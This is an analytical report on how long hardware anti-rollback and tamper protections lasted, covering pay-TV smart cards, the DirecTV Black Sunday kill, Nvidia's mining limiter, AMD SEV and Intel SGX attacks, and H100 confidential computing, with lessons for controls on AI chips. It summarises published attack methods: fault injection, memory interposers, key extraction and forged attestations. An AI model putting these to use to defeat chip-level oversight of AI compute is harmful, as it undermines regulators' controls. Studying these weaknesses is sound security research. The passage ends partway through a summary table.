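
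A private market delays publication because buyers pay partly for secrecy. Once Apple learns of a software flaw, it can fix it for everyone, and the seller loses future sales. The seller risks less with a boot ROM flaw, because Apple can't fix phones already sold, but publication still lets competitors copy the method and helps Apple correct the next chip. One competitor, Elcomsoft, called the 2026 flaw an "unexpected release" in *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026) and was publishing its own work on it within four weeks.

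Several groups found the same flaw in the Switch, and once one of them had published, the others had little reason to hold back. On the iPhone, a group that finds a flaw may sell it, and so may the next group to find it. Spyware cases suggest how long such flaws can stay secret. In June 2023 the security company Kaspersky announced it had found spyware on its employees' iPhones, with traces of infection going back to 2019. In March 2026 researchers disclosed a set of iPhone attacks that had passed from a commercial surveillance company to suspected Russian spies and then to criminals. Both cases involved software flaws rather than anti-rollback, but the incentives to keep quiet were the same.

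Leaked lists only partly fill the gap, because they give results without methods. Nobody has publicly demonstrated passcode guessing on an iPhone XR, so its counter remains unbroken under the definition of a first public break, even though a company was apparently selling police ways around it. An unbroken record is therefore weaker evidence of security for an iPhone than for a console.

The iPhone 12's counter has now gone more than six years without a published break. Cellebrite's 2024 list is better evidence of the counter's strength, because the company had paying customers waiting and could not yet serve them. But the list covers only one company at one time, and it would not show whether a government with its own laboratory had broken the counter.

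## Pay-television cards: security designed to be replaced

Apple protects the iPhone's passcode counter with a separate chip inside the phone. Satellite broadcasters began storing their secrets on separate chips in the late 1980s, but they put the chips on smart cards, which look like credit cards and slot into the set-top box. If somebody broke the card's security, the broadcaster could post a new card to every subscriber.

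### How a card decides whether someone may watch

Anyone with a dish can receive a satellite's signal, so the broadcaster scrambles the picture and gives paying subscribers the means to restore it. Kuhn (1996), in *Some technical details about Videocrypt*, describes the system used by Sky, the main British satellite broadcaster. VideoCrypt cut each line of the picture at one of 256 points and swapped the two pieces. Restoring the picture took four steps:

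1. Several times a second, the broadcaster sent a 32-byte message with the picture, and the box passed it to the card.
2. The card checked the message's signature. If the message contained that card's number, the card carried out the order in it, such as switching a channel on or off.
3. About every 2.5 seconds, a card with a current subscription combined a message with a secret and returned a 60-bit number.
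4. The box used this number to work out where the broadcaster had cut each line, and put the pieces back in order.

*Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), gives the card's calculation as CW = MAC(K; M1, M2, M3, M4). The card computes CW, the number that unlocks the picture, from a master key K and the messages M1 to M4. Every box received the same picture, so every card had to return the same CW and hold the same K. Anyone who extracted K from one card could therefore make any number of pirate cards.

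Cards also kept working until they received an order to stop. The signal had room for only about ten messages a second, so sending individual permission to five million subscribers would have taken almost six days. Broadcasters therefore mostly sent orders to switch off the cards of people who had stopped paying. Hobbyists wrote programs that blocked those orders before they reached the card, much as an attacker can keep a device on old software by hiding updates from it.

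### Why the card comes out of the box

Broadcasters separated the card from the box to save money. According to Anderson, the box contained the expensive scrambling hardware, which could stay in use for many years, while the cheap card held the keys and other parts that might need changing after an attack. A card still cost several dollars, and a subscription usually brought in less than $20 a month, so broadcasters did not want to replace cards more than once a year.

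Broadcasters had good reason to expect attacks. Schneier and Shostack (1999) argue in *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do* that smart cards differ from ordinary computers because different and hostile parties may control the processor, the data, the programs and the network. In pay television, the broadcaster owned the secret, another company made the card, and the subscriber kept it at home. A subscriber could save money by breaking the card's security and could keep trying for as long as the card stayed in service.

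Kömmerling and Kuhn (1999), in *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors*, survey ways to extract a card's secrets, including probing its wiring, cutting it with a laser, injecting faults and measuring its power use. Attackers had already used many of these against widely sold pay-television systems. Anderson and Kuhn write in *Tamper Resistance* that "smartcards are broken routinely".

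### Card by card

Pirates usually sold their cards without explaining how they made them. A pirate card on open sale still counts as a public break, because anyone can buy one and see that it works.

| Card | In service from | Piracy known by | Next card from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky 07 | Early 1993 or before | Early 1993 | May 1994 |
| Sky 09 | May 1994 | Mid-1995 | October 1995 |
| Sky 10 | October 1995 | Date unclear | Before March 2000 |
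| Sky 11 and 12 | Series 12 by March 2000 | Private breaks only | VideoCrypt ended in October 2001 |
| DirecTV, first card | June 1994 | Soon after launch | Late 1996 |
| DirecTV H | Late 1996 | Early 1997 | Early 1999 |
| DirecTV HU | Early 1999 | January 2001 | April 2002 |
| DirecTV, fourth card | April 2002 | None known | Unclear |

In early 1993 someone obtained the secrets of Sky's 07 card. Kuhn did not know whether they came from an insider at the manufacturer or from a card. He noticed that a date code in Sky's messages jumped from May to August 1994 when Sky changed to its next card, which might mean Sky made the change three months earlier than planned.

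Sky distributed the 09 card in spring 1994 and switched to the card's new secret on 18 May, and every pirate card stopped working. But by the middle of 1995 Sky was again losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards, according to Anderson. Most came by post from Dublin, because Ireland had not yet outlawed them. The 09 card therefore withstood pirates for about 13 months at most.

Between replacements, Sky tried to disable pirate cards over the air. These cards copied only the functions needed to restore the picture, so they reacted to unusual messages slightly differently from genuine cards. Sky sent such messages several times in 1993 and 1995, and each time the pirates easily corrected their software. The 09 card could also run small programs sent inside the messages, and a pirate card that ran them differently would return the wrong number. Anderson considers this one of the more effective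 tricks, but Kuhn wrote in *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems* that surprises of this kind worked for only a few days.

Sky switched to the 10 card on 31 October 1995. It contained a second, custom-made chip that made it harder to copy. *Frequently Answered Questions (FAQ) about Season7* (Kuhn, 2000) reports that two commercial pirates, one in Ireland and one in Germany, still worked out the card's secret algorithm independently, though it never became public. Specialists then broke the 11 and 12 cards but kept quiet about it. Sky stopped using VideoCrypt on 1 October 2001, when it ended its analogue broadcasts.

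Piracy became less visible only partly because the chips improved. Anderson writes that custom circuits left only a handful of laboratories able to attack the cards, and that the industry hired many of them as consultants and watched the rest. The European Union required its members to outlaw commercial card piracy by May 2000. Sky also pursued individual pirates, including Chris Cary, who had paid a Canadian company $105,000 to reverse-engineer Sky's card. When the British authorities did not want to prosecute, Sky brought the case itself and won.

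The American satellite broadcaster DirecTV started its service on 17 June 1994, according to the company's testimony to the US Senate (Hartenstein, 2003). McCormac reported in *Has DSS Been Hacked?* that pirates were preparing to sell cards for it for $150 and up. DirecTV's pirates found a refuge in Canada, as Sky's did in Ireland. DirecTV had no licence to broadcast in Canada, and selling hacked cards was legal there.

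### Sixty-three updates and an endless loop

DirecTV's H card came with receivers sold from late 1996 to early 1999. Pirates wanted these cards because they could alter the cards' software to unlock every channel. DirecTV could also change this software by satellite. The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) describes the four-year contest that followed.

DirecTV began by broadcasting programs that searched cards for altered software and damaged it. But a pirate with a card programmer could undo damage to rewritable memory by writing the earlier contents back. Pirates also learned to make altered cards read-only, so that DirecTV's programs could no longer change them. They were returning cards to a state that DirecTV had withdrawn, or keeping them in one, which is what anti-rollback is meant to prevent.

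In about 1999 DirecTV began using something like a ratchet. It sent a few bytes of data to every H card and reprogrammed the receivers to reject any card without them. Read-only cards stopped working until their owners added the data by hand or made the cards writable again. DirecTV kept doing this and had made 63 updates by November 2000. The receivers, not the cards, checked whether a card was up to date.

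By then the pirates had worked out that the pieces of data formed a program, and that DirecTV could probably use it to disable their cards permanently. Knowing this did not help them much, because a card without the data could not show any television.

DirecTV sent the final command on the evening of Sunday 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl. According to an analysis on a hacking website, the command wrote an endless loop into a part of the H card's memory that could be written only once. The altered card stopped working, and restoring an old copy of its software would not remove the loop because the change, like a burned fuse, was permanent.

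One pirate told The Register that it was a mystery why DirecTV had waited since November. The Super Bowl is an obvious explanation. Anderson also notes that broadcasters could do more harm to a pirate by letting the business grow first, because a shutdown would then ruin the pirate's reputation with more customers.

### How many cards died, and how piracy recovered

DirecTV at first refused to confirm the attack. Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game* later quoted a spokesman as calling it "by far our most successful effort". Outside estimates of the number of cards destroyed vary enormously:

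- The Register reported thousands.
- Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack* quotes a *Wired* article that put the figure at tens of thousands. It also repeats an estimate of 100,000 cards, and says that the attack removed 98% of the hackers' ability to steal the signal.
- The Los Angeles Business Journal wrote of hundreds of thousands.

The 98% figure deserves little weight because the estimates are so far apart. Nobody had a register of pirate cards, and an owner whose card stopped working was unlikely to report it.

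Piracy recovered in several ways. Some pirates used a computer in place of a card and were reportedly unaffected. Hacked versions of the newer HU card were already appearing on the grey market. Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* found dozens of websites selling workarounds for the damaged cards. It also reported that the attack was believed to have disabled data in rewritable memory, which conflicts with the account of a write-once loop. If that was true of some cards, it would help explain how anyone could repair them. Another DirecTV spokesman told the Los Angeles Business Journal that such attacks were "a short-term solution".

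DirecTV's longer-term solution was to replace the cards again. In April 2002 it began mailing its fourth generation of cards to more than 10 million customers, who had three weeks to activate a new card after receiving it. In its announcement, carried in Widescreen Review's *DIRECTV To Begin Distribution Of New Generation Access Cards* (2002), the company said that its service was built on "renewable security" and that it had long planned to change cards regularly.

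According to Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again*, DirecTV expected to send out over 15 million cards in six months for "several tens of millions of dollars", or a few dollars per card. Customers with several receivers had to put the right card in each one. Pirates could keep using the old cards until DirecTV turned off the signal that supported them, so a six-month swap left the old weakness open for about that long.

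Replacing cards cost much more than attacking them. Cary spent $105,000 to get the design of a Sky card. DirecTV's card swap cost several hundred times as much, though its system was different. DirecTV could afford this because it spread the cost across millions of monthly subscriptions. A swap also made the pirates' stock worthless and forced them to start their research again.

### What a new card could not repair

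A new card can fix only weaknesses in the card itself. Kuhn identified two weaknesses in VideoCrypt that replacing cards would not fix. One was that all cards tuned to a channel gave the same answers, so a subscriber could record a card's answers during a programme and share them with people who had taped the scrambled picture. Hobbyists exchanged such recordings over the internet when nobody had a working copy of Sky's latest card.

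The other weakness was in the scrambling. Neighbouring lines of a television picture are nearly identical, so a computer can try all 256 cut points and choose the one at which the lines match best. In 1995, doing this in real time required a university supercomputer, but by 2000 a PC could do it. If cheap computers had been fast enough earlier, pirates would not have needed to break the card, and Sky would have had to replace the boxes, which the removable card was supposed to avoid.

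Better key management could also reduce the number of cards that needed replacing. Eurocrypt, another European system, arranged its keys in a branching tree, with one subscriber's card at the end of each branch. If pirates copied one card's key, the broadcaster could send a new master key to everyone else using the keys on the other branches. For ten million subscribers, the tree would have about 24 levels, and sending the new key would take fewer than 50 messages. But the broadcaster first had to find out which subscriber's key the pirates were using.

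Kuhn proposed giving each card ten keys, one from each of ten groups of 30, and using them to deliver new secrets. Suppose pirates open 20 cards. The chance that they have found any particular key is 1 − (29/30)^20, or about 49%. A genuine card needs replacing only if they have found all ten of its keys, and the chance of that is about 0.49^10, or 0.08%. A broadcaster with ten million cards would replace about 8,000. Kuhn wanted designers to plan for this kind of recovery from the start, because pirates who saw a million dollars in profit would reverse-engineer any security chip within weeks.

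### Did a card maker help to break its rivals' cards?

Two competitors accused NDS, which supplied cards to Sky and DirecTV, of helping pirates break the competitors' cards. Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation owned about 80% of NDS.

In 2002 the French company Canal Plus sued NDS for $1 billion. It alleged that NDS engineers in Israel had broken its card and that an employee had leaked the code to a hacking website, which led to widespread counterfeiting. Out-Law News' *NDS calls $1 billion TV smart card cracking lawsuit baseless* reported about 100,000 counterfeit cards in Britain, where the broadcaster ITV Digital claimed to have lost £100 million. NDS called the allegations "outrageous and baseless" and blamed Canal Plus's poor technology. NDS's chief executive, Abe Peled, said that "all smart cards can be hacked if left in the field long enough", which was why NDS replaced its cards regularly.

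By contrast, the chief executive of the American broadcaster EchoStar (later Dish Network), Charlie Ergen, thought the hardware should "last forever", according to testimony reported in Next TV's *Jury Mulls Value of Satellite Pirates’ Booty*. EchoStar sued NDS in 2003 over a December 2000 internet posting that exposed EchoStar's security system. The Ninth Circuit's *EchoStar Satellite Corporation v. NDS Group PLC* (2010), an appeal court's decision on legal costs, says that EchoStar had spent over $94 million replacing all its cards. Satellite Today's *U.S. District Court Rules For Dish In Conditional Access Suit* (2008) puts the number of cards at more than 9 million, which works out at about $10 each.

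The case went to a four-week trial in 2008, with almost $2 billion at stake. According to Satellite Today, EchoStar claimed that NDS had reverse-engineered EchoStar's cards, exposing the company to a wave of piracy. NDS argued that EchoStar's system had been easy to attack, that its weaknesses were on the internet as early as 1998, and that EchoStar just wanted someone else to pay for the new cards.

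In May 2008 the jury found that NDS had broken communications and piracy laws, but awarded EchoStar only $45.69 in actual damages and $1,500 in statutory damages. The Ninth Circuit explained that these findings concerned one test, in which NDS received EchoStar's signal without permission while trying out a piracy method. The jury rejected the main claim, that NDS was responsible for the December 2000 posting.

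Both companies said they had won, but the appeal court considered NDS the real winner and ordered EchoStar to pay it $17.9 million in legal fees. After the US Supreme Court refused to hear the case, the US District Court for the Central District of California confirmed that sum in its *Amended Final Judgment* of February 2012. The judgment also barred NDS from receiving EchoStar's signal without authorisation.

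A month later the BBC programme *Panorama* made a similar allegation about ONdigital, later renamed ITV Digital. Advanced Television's *NDS denies BBC pay-TV hack claims* (2012) reports the claim that NDS deliberately leaked ONdigital's card codes through a pirate website, and that the leak contributed to the broadcaster's closure in 2002. The man behind the site said NDS had supplied the codes and encouraged their spread. NDS denied this and said it had used the site to catch hackers.

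The 2008 verdict decided whether EchoStar had proved its case against NDS, but did not establish who had published the information. A card maker that breaks a competitor's card normally has no reason to publish the result, so such breaks may be missing from the public record.

### Later cards with no known public break

DirecTV had planned to take over the design of its cards but signed a new six-year contract with NDS in March 2004, according to informitv's *NDS reports results* (2004). DirecTV Group's *Form 10-K* (2005), its annual report for 2004, says the company was still giving customers more advanced cards to fight signal theft. It had 13.9 million subscribers in the United States by then.

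Nobody is publicly known to have broken DirecTV's fourth card. The same seems to be true of the cards for VideoGuard, the digital system Sky adopted after VideoCrypt. After the 2008 verdict, World Screen's *NDS Escapes $1 Billion Piracy Claims* quoted NDS claiming a "current record of zero piracy". NDS had an interest in saying so at the end of a piracy trial, but pirates selling working cards to the public would have been easy to notice.

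If the claim was correct, DirecTV had gone about six years since the 2002 swap without visible piracy, while the HU card had lasted about two years at most. But no single card had to last all six years, and once a broadcaster withdraws an unbroken card, nobody will learn how much longer it would have lasted. Specialists had also broken Sky's 11 and 12 cards without making it public, and the same could have happened to later cards. Pay television became a less attractive target after 2008, when subscriptions peaked at 75% of American households and viewers began moving to streaming services such as Netflix.

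## Graphics cards and server chips: Nvidia's mining limit and confidential computing

In 2021 Nvidia tried to limit what the owners of a graphics card could compute. This is closer to what a regulator might want from an AI chip than a pay-television card's limits on what its owner could watch.

### Nvidia's mining limit

Many people were buying graphics cards to mine ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Miners earned ether by guessing answers to a mathematical puzzle, so a faster card earned more. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced Nvidia's response on 18 February. The driver (the software through which a computer controls the card) for the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and roughly halve its speed, so that more cards would go to gamers. Nvidia would sell miners a separate range of processors.

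The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February, and the limit failed 18 days later through Nvidia's mistake. On 15 March TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3060 Hashrate Limiter Defeated* (2021) reported that driver 470.05, a test version for developers, let the card mine at full speed. According to Notebookcheck, the card made 45 to 50 million guesses a second, compared with 25 million under the limit. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but Notebookcheck found that anyone could still download it.

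Nvidia had told reporters that the limit was "not just a driver thing". Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* explains that it required a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. Such a handshake can reject a driver that an outsider has altered, but driver 470.05 came from Nvidia itself. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* called the episode a prime example of software security being only as strong as its weakest link.

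The mistake also left Nvidia with a rollback problem. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported that driver 466.27 restored the limit, but a miner who had kept 470.05 had no reason to install it. The repaired driver also had a lower version number than the faulty one, so a ratchet that compared those numbers would have accepted the faulty driver and rejected the repaired one. A maker therefore needs a separate security version number.

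Nvidia had more control over cards it had not yet made. It extended the limit to new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate" (Windows Central, *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti*). It had already promised not to slow down cards that people owned (PC Gamer, *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*), so older cards of the same models could keep mining at full speed.

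Outsiders took longer than Nvidia to defeat the limit. Mining programs recovered part of the lost speed during 2021 and all of it in May 2022, a little over 14 months after the RTX 3060's launch. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so Nvidia had little reason to try another repair.

### Recognising a forbidden workload

Some early reports that miners had beaten the limit were wrong. According to Tyson (2021), *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, these miners were collecting Ravencoin, not ether, so they had not defeated the Ethereum detector.

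Nvidia's detector checked for particular features of Ethereum's algorithm, so it could miss other kinds of mining. A broader detector might have slowed down legitimate work. As Wuebbling pointed out, people also use these cards for weather simulation, gene sequencing and deep learning.

Ethereum mining should also be easier to recognise than most workloads. Every miner had to compute the same published function exactly, or the network would reject the result. AI developers can change the order of the calculations, the precision of the numbers or the design of the model and still get a useful system. A limit on AI training would have to recognise all these variants without slowing permitted work that looks similar.

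### Hiding data from the server's owner

A company that rents part of a server normally has to trust the server's owner, whose hypervisor runs the customers' virtual machines and can read their memory. Confidential computing, a protection built into server chips, is meant to keep a customer's data secret even from the owner. Like an untrusted cloud provider, the owner of a regulated AI chip would have physical possession of the hardware and might have a reason to deceive someone far away.

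AMD introduced its version, Secure Encrypted Virtualization, in 2016. A small security processor inside the main chip manages a separate key for each virtual machine, and the chip encrypts the machine's data before sending it to the memory chips. The hypervisor can still start and stop the virtual machine but should be able to read its data only in encrypted form. Intel's similar technologies are SGX, which protects part of a program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine.

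Encryption alone is not enough, because a dishonest provider could claim to use it and then run the customer's software without it. Customers therefore also need attestation. Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, describe how AMD's first version worked:

1. Each chip has a unique secret in its fuses, from which it computes a private endorsement key.
2. AMD signs a certificate for the matching public key, which confirms that the key belongs to a genuine AMD chip.
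3. When the provider loads the customer's virtual machine, the security processor computes a fingerprint of its contents. It sends this to the customer over a connection that the endorsement key vouches for.
4. The customer checks the certificate and the fingerprint, and only then sends the password that unlocks the confidential data.

The customer never sees the server, so anyone who has the endorsement key can give the right answers without protecting anything.

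### Old AMD firmware that still passed as trusted

Buhren and colleagues studied AMD's first generation of Epyc server chips, which went on sale in 2017. They found flaws in the security processor's firmware that let them extract the endorsement keys of three chips. AMD had already fixed the flaws, but the chips accepted any firmware AMD had ever signed. A provider could therefore install an old version, extract the key, then return to the latest version.

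The customer could not detect this. The endorsement key did not depend on the firmware version and stayed valid for the life of the chip, so a key extracted through old firmware still worked after an update. AMD confirmed that it could make the chips reject all existing firmware by revoking the key that had signed it. But customers could not check whether a particular chip was running the replacement firmware, and endorsement keys already extracted would still work.

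These chips had no effective anti-rollback, so the 2019 study doesn't show how long anti-rollback withstands attackers. AMD had fixed its firmware but left the old release usable, like the Android makers who fixed flaws without raising the minimum version.

Buhren and colleagues proposed making the endorsement key depend on the firmware version, and AMD adopted a similar design in a later version of its technology, called SEV-SNP. It uses a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. In simplified form, the chip starts with a secret *s* and computes the secret for firmware version *v* by applying the hash function *H* repeatedly:

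secret for version *v* = *H* applied 255 − *v* times to *s*

Version 4 therefore takes 251 hashes and version 3 takes 252. Firmware at version 4 can hash its secret once more to get the secret for version 3, but firmware at version 3 would have to reverse the hash function to get version 4's. The chip repeats this process for each part of the firmware that has its own version number, and computes its endorsement key from the final result.

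A customer can then require a certificate for version 4 or later. If an attacker uses a flaw in version 3 to steal that version's key, the customer will reject the version 3 certificate. The chip can still run the old firmware, but the attacker should be unable to pass it off as new.

### Forty-two dollars of equipment

AMD's new design relied on the chip running only genuine firmware, because the version number is part of what AMD signs. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) showed in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* that fault injection could get around this. They disturbed the chip's power supply to make the boot ROM accept their own key in place of AMD's, and could then run their own firmware on the security processor.

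Attackers who run their own firmware can make it report any version number. This let Buhren and Krachenfels obtain secrets from which they could compute a chip's endorsement key for every possible version. Someone with the PlayStation 3's signing key could also relabel software at will, but Buhren and Krachenfels did this without learning AMD's signing key.

The equipment cost about $42, and preparing one server took less than four hours. The attack worked on all three generations of AMD server chips that then offered the technology. AMD launched the third generation, which was the first with version-dependent keys, in March 2021. The study appeared that August, so the new protection lasted five months at most. AMD acknowledged the findings but declined to comment officially on the attack.

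Buhren and Krachenfels suggested computing the key from a fingerprint of the firmware rather than from its declared version. An attacker's firmware would then produce a different, useless key. Apple has used a related method to protect iPhone data since the A10 chip. The practical drawback for AMD is that every update, even one unrelated to security, would change the endorsement key.

Some attacks do not require physical access. In 2026 Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, a software-only attack on how AMD server chips set up their internal connections at start-up. The attack worked every time, and a malicious cloud provider could use it to read and change the memory of protected virtual machines and to forge attestations.

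### Cheap attacks on server memory

In autumn 2025, two academic teams published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that use a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The "TEE" in TEE.fail stands for "trusted execution environment", a general term for protected areas like those in Intel's and AMD's chips.

| Attack | Made public | Equipment cost | Products affected | Consequence |
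|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 30 September 2025 | Under €50 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Access to data in protected memory |
| WireTap | About 1 October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Theft of an attestation key for SGX |
| TEE.fail | 28 October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Newer Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Forged Intel attestations, and theft of keys from an AMD-protected virtual machine |

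The cost figures come from KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers developed Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham; from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*; and from *TEE.fail* by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026). DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 among the affected products. AMD's newest affected chips had been on sale for only about a year.

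People had greatly overestimated the cost of such attacks. Chuang and colleagues cite earlier research that put the equipment at about $170,000, at least 170 times what Chuang's team spent. Xbox 360 hobbyists had made a similar mistake about fault injection. A security estimate that assumes attackers need expensive equipment can become outdated without any change to the product, if someone finds a cheaper method or used equipment comes on the market.

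The TEE.fail attacker must also control the server's operating system, which a server's owner normally does. Once the equipment is ready, the attack takes three minutes according to a report quoted in Schneier (2025), *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, or about 15 minutes according to a forum article, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The article adds that the team forged an attestation with nonsensical contents and still received Intel's highest trust rating.

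Part of the weakness came from a deliberate trade-off. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier version of SGX for PCs protected memory against tampering and replay but could cover only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up some of these protections on servers to cover up to a terabyte. Apple kept replay protection for the Secure Enclave, which has far less memory to protect. Intel has said it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update.

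### Attacks the makers do not promise to stop

Intel and AMD both replied that their products were not meant to resist these attacks. Intel said that it still considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope after TEE.fail. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation, for the same reason. It gave a similar answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, about an attack reported by researchers from KU Leuven and other universities. SecurityWeek reported that Intel responded to Battering RAM by recommending physical protection for servers and mentioning an encryption feature on some Xeon processors that could offer more protection.

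A threat model is a list of the attackers and attacks that a product is designed to resist. In their threat models, Intel and AMD assume that a trustworthy operator controls access to the building. That is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers or other customers. But some businesses use these chips because they do not trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues give the example of cryptocurrency networks that let anyone with an approved attestation join from anywhere. KU Leuven warned that maintenance staff or a government conducting surveillance could also get the physical access needed for an attack.

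AI-chip controls aimed at a chip's owner would face the same problem. The owner controls the building, can open the server and can take as long as necessary. The attacks that Intel and AMD exclude are therefore among the first a regulator would have to consider. A product's use in confidential computing is not evidence that it can withstand attacks by its owner, though neither company has broken a promise. Purpose-built enclosures could make physical access harder.

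### Confidential computing on Nvidia's AI chips

Nvidia added confidential computing to its data-centre chips with the H100. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), a company white paper, describes a private identity key that Nvidia burns into each chip's fuses. Nvidia keeps the public key and destroys all other copies of the private one. The H100 encrypts data travelling to and from the server's processor, and changes a number in the encryption with every message so that an attacker cannot replay an old message.

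Nertney's threat model is broader than Intel's or AMD's. It covers software rollback, replay and "basic physical attacks", including devices that tap the connections to the chip or to the server's memory. It excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial-of-service attacks. However, the H100's confidential mode requires a processor with its own protected mode, and Nertney leaves the protection of data in the server's memory to that processor's maker. Nvidia therefore depended on Intel and AMD to stop devices that tap the server's memory, a kind of attack they had excluded.

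TEE.fail exploited this dependence. Chuang and colleagues forged an Intel processor's attestation and presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They ran AI software with no protection, though a user checking both attestations would have believed it was secure. They did not need to extract a key from the Nvidia chip or put old firmware on it.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 study by Gu, Valdez and colleagues from IBM and Ohio State University, examined the H100 more directly. When the chip starts, its security processors check Nvidia's signature on each piece of firmware. The chip then computes an attestation key from measurements of the firmware and a secret in its fuses, much as Buhren and Krachenfels had recommended for AMD. The permanent identity key signs a certificate for this attestation key, so the scheme still depends on the identity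 key staying secret.

The team also tested how much the server's owner could see by trying to read about 4.2 million locations in the chip's control area. In confidential mode, 99.78% of them returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. Nvidia has not published what most of these locations do, so Gu and colleagues could not tell whether they posed a risk.

The H100 also did not fully protect messages between the server and the chip. It encrypted the contents of commands but left information about the message queue readable and open to change, which might let an attacker repeat, reorder or drop some commands. The time taken by large data transfers could reveal their size.

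These weaknesses are much less serious than losing a key. Gu and colleagues did not report extracting the identity key or returning the chip to withdrawn firmware, but their experiments focused mainly on data transfers and did not seriously test the H100's anti-rollback protection. Much of Nvidia's software is also secret, so the team could only infer how some of it worked.

The H100's main memory is inside the same package as the processor, so an attacker cannot reach it with the kind of device used in TEE.fail. Gu and colleagues say that opening the package to tap this memory would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip. Nvidia excludes such attacks from its threat model, and a state with many spare chips could accept losing some of them.

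### Why one stolen key matters for many machines

Server chips have individual keys, unlike Sky's pay-television cards, which shared a master key. Even so, a key stolen from one chip can cause harm far beyond that chip.

Suppose a customer will send confidential data to any genuine AMD processor. An attacker buys one, extracts its endorsement key and copies the key to other computers. Each of those computers can then answer the customer's challenge as if it were the original processor. The customer receives a valid signature but cannot tell where the key is or what the computer is running.

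In the 2019 study, Buhren and colleagues showed that an attacker could use a stolen key to pose as a safe destination when a provider moved a virtual machine between servers. This worked even if the original server was fully up to date, and the stolen key could come from any other chip. Their method relied on flaws in old firmware and worked only on first-generation chips. The 2021 attack did not depend on such flaws and worked on all three generations. Either method let an attacker extract the key from a purchased processor without entering the victim's data centre. Chuang and colleagues found that one extracted Intel key let them sign false attestations on any processor.

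The maker can revoke a stolen key's certificate if it knows which key was stolen. Buhren and colleagues gave AMD the keys they had extracted so that it could revoke the certificates, and Nvidia's attestation software checks whether a chip's certificates have been revoked. But a thief who uses a key quietly may give the maker no reason to suspect the chip it came from.

A stricter customer could keep a list of approved chips and accept each one only once at a time. An attacker would then need 1,000 different keys to impersonate 1,000 chips, because copies of one key wouldn't work. Some cryptocurrency networks are adopting lists of processors known to be in secure buildings, according to Chuang and colleagues, while others check that a server is in a trusted cloud. A list keeps out keys from processors bought elsewhere, but someone with access to a listed server could still extract its key.

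## How long the protections held and why they failed

Seventeen of these protections, from satellite television cards to AMD's server chips, have dates reliable enough to compare. Attackers have publicly broken thirteen of them, and the other four have no known public break.

Some dates depend on what counts as a break. The December 2006 attack on the Xbox 360 let people run unsigned programs, but it did not return a repaired console to withdrawn software. The Xbox 360's survival time therefore ends in August 2007, when the first attack that did so was published. George Hotz's attack on the PlayStation 3 in early 2010 does not count either. Benadjila and Renard note that it neither defeated secure boot nor allowed copied games, which explains why nobody sold it as a modchip. PlayStation 3 owners found a way back to withdrawn firmware later that year, by December.

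Models that share a flaw count as one case, measured from the launch of the oldest. A line of unbroken models from one maker is counted the same way. The cases exclude AMD's first protected server chips, which had no effective anti-rollback to break, and Nvidia's H100, because nobody has published a serious attempt to break its anti-rollback.

| Protection | First sale | First public break | Scalable break | Weakness | What repaired it | Likely motive |
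|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's mining limit | Feb 2021 | Mar 2021 (18 days) | Same | Nvidia released a driver without the limit | An update that owners could refuse | Mining income |
| iPhone server approval, first design | Jun 2009 | Sep 2009 (0.3 years) | Same | Replay of saved approvals | An update, with gaps | Unapproved software |
| DirecTV H card | Late 1996 | Early 1997 (about 0.3 years) | Same | Rewritable card memory | New cards | Free television |
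| AMD keys tied to the firmware version | Mar 2021 | Aug 2021 (0.4 years) | Same | Fault injection | Nothing on existing chips | Academic research |
| Switch | Mar 2017 | Apr 2018 (1.1 years) | Same | Boot ROM flaw | New consoles only | Own programs, free games |
| Sky 09 card | May 1994 | Mid-1995 (1.1 years) | Same | Copied secrets | New cards | Free television |
| Xbox 360 | Nov 2005 | Aug 2007 (1.8 years) | Aug 2011 (5.8 years) | A check that leaked its progress; later, fault injection | An update in 2008; new circuit boards after 2011 | Linux, own programs |
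| DirecTV HU card | Early 1999 | Jan 2001 (2.0 years) | Same | Not published | New cards | Free television |
| iPhone 5c passcode counter | Sep 2013 | Sep 2016 (3.0 years) | None shown by then | Count that attackers could restore | Later chip designs | Access to locked phones |
| PlayStation 3 | Nov 2006 | Late 2010 (4.1 years) | Same | Exposed service key, then signing key | New consoles only | Free games, Linux |
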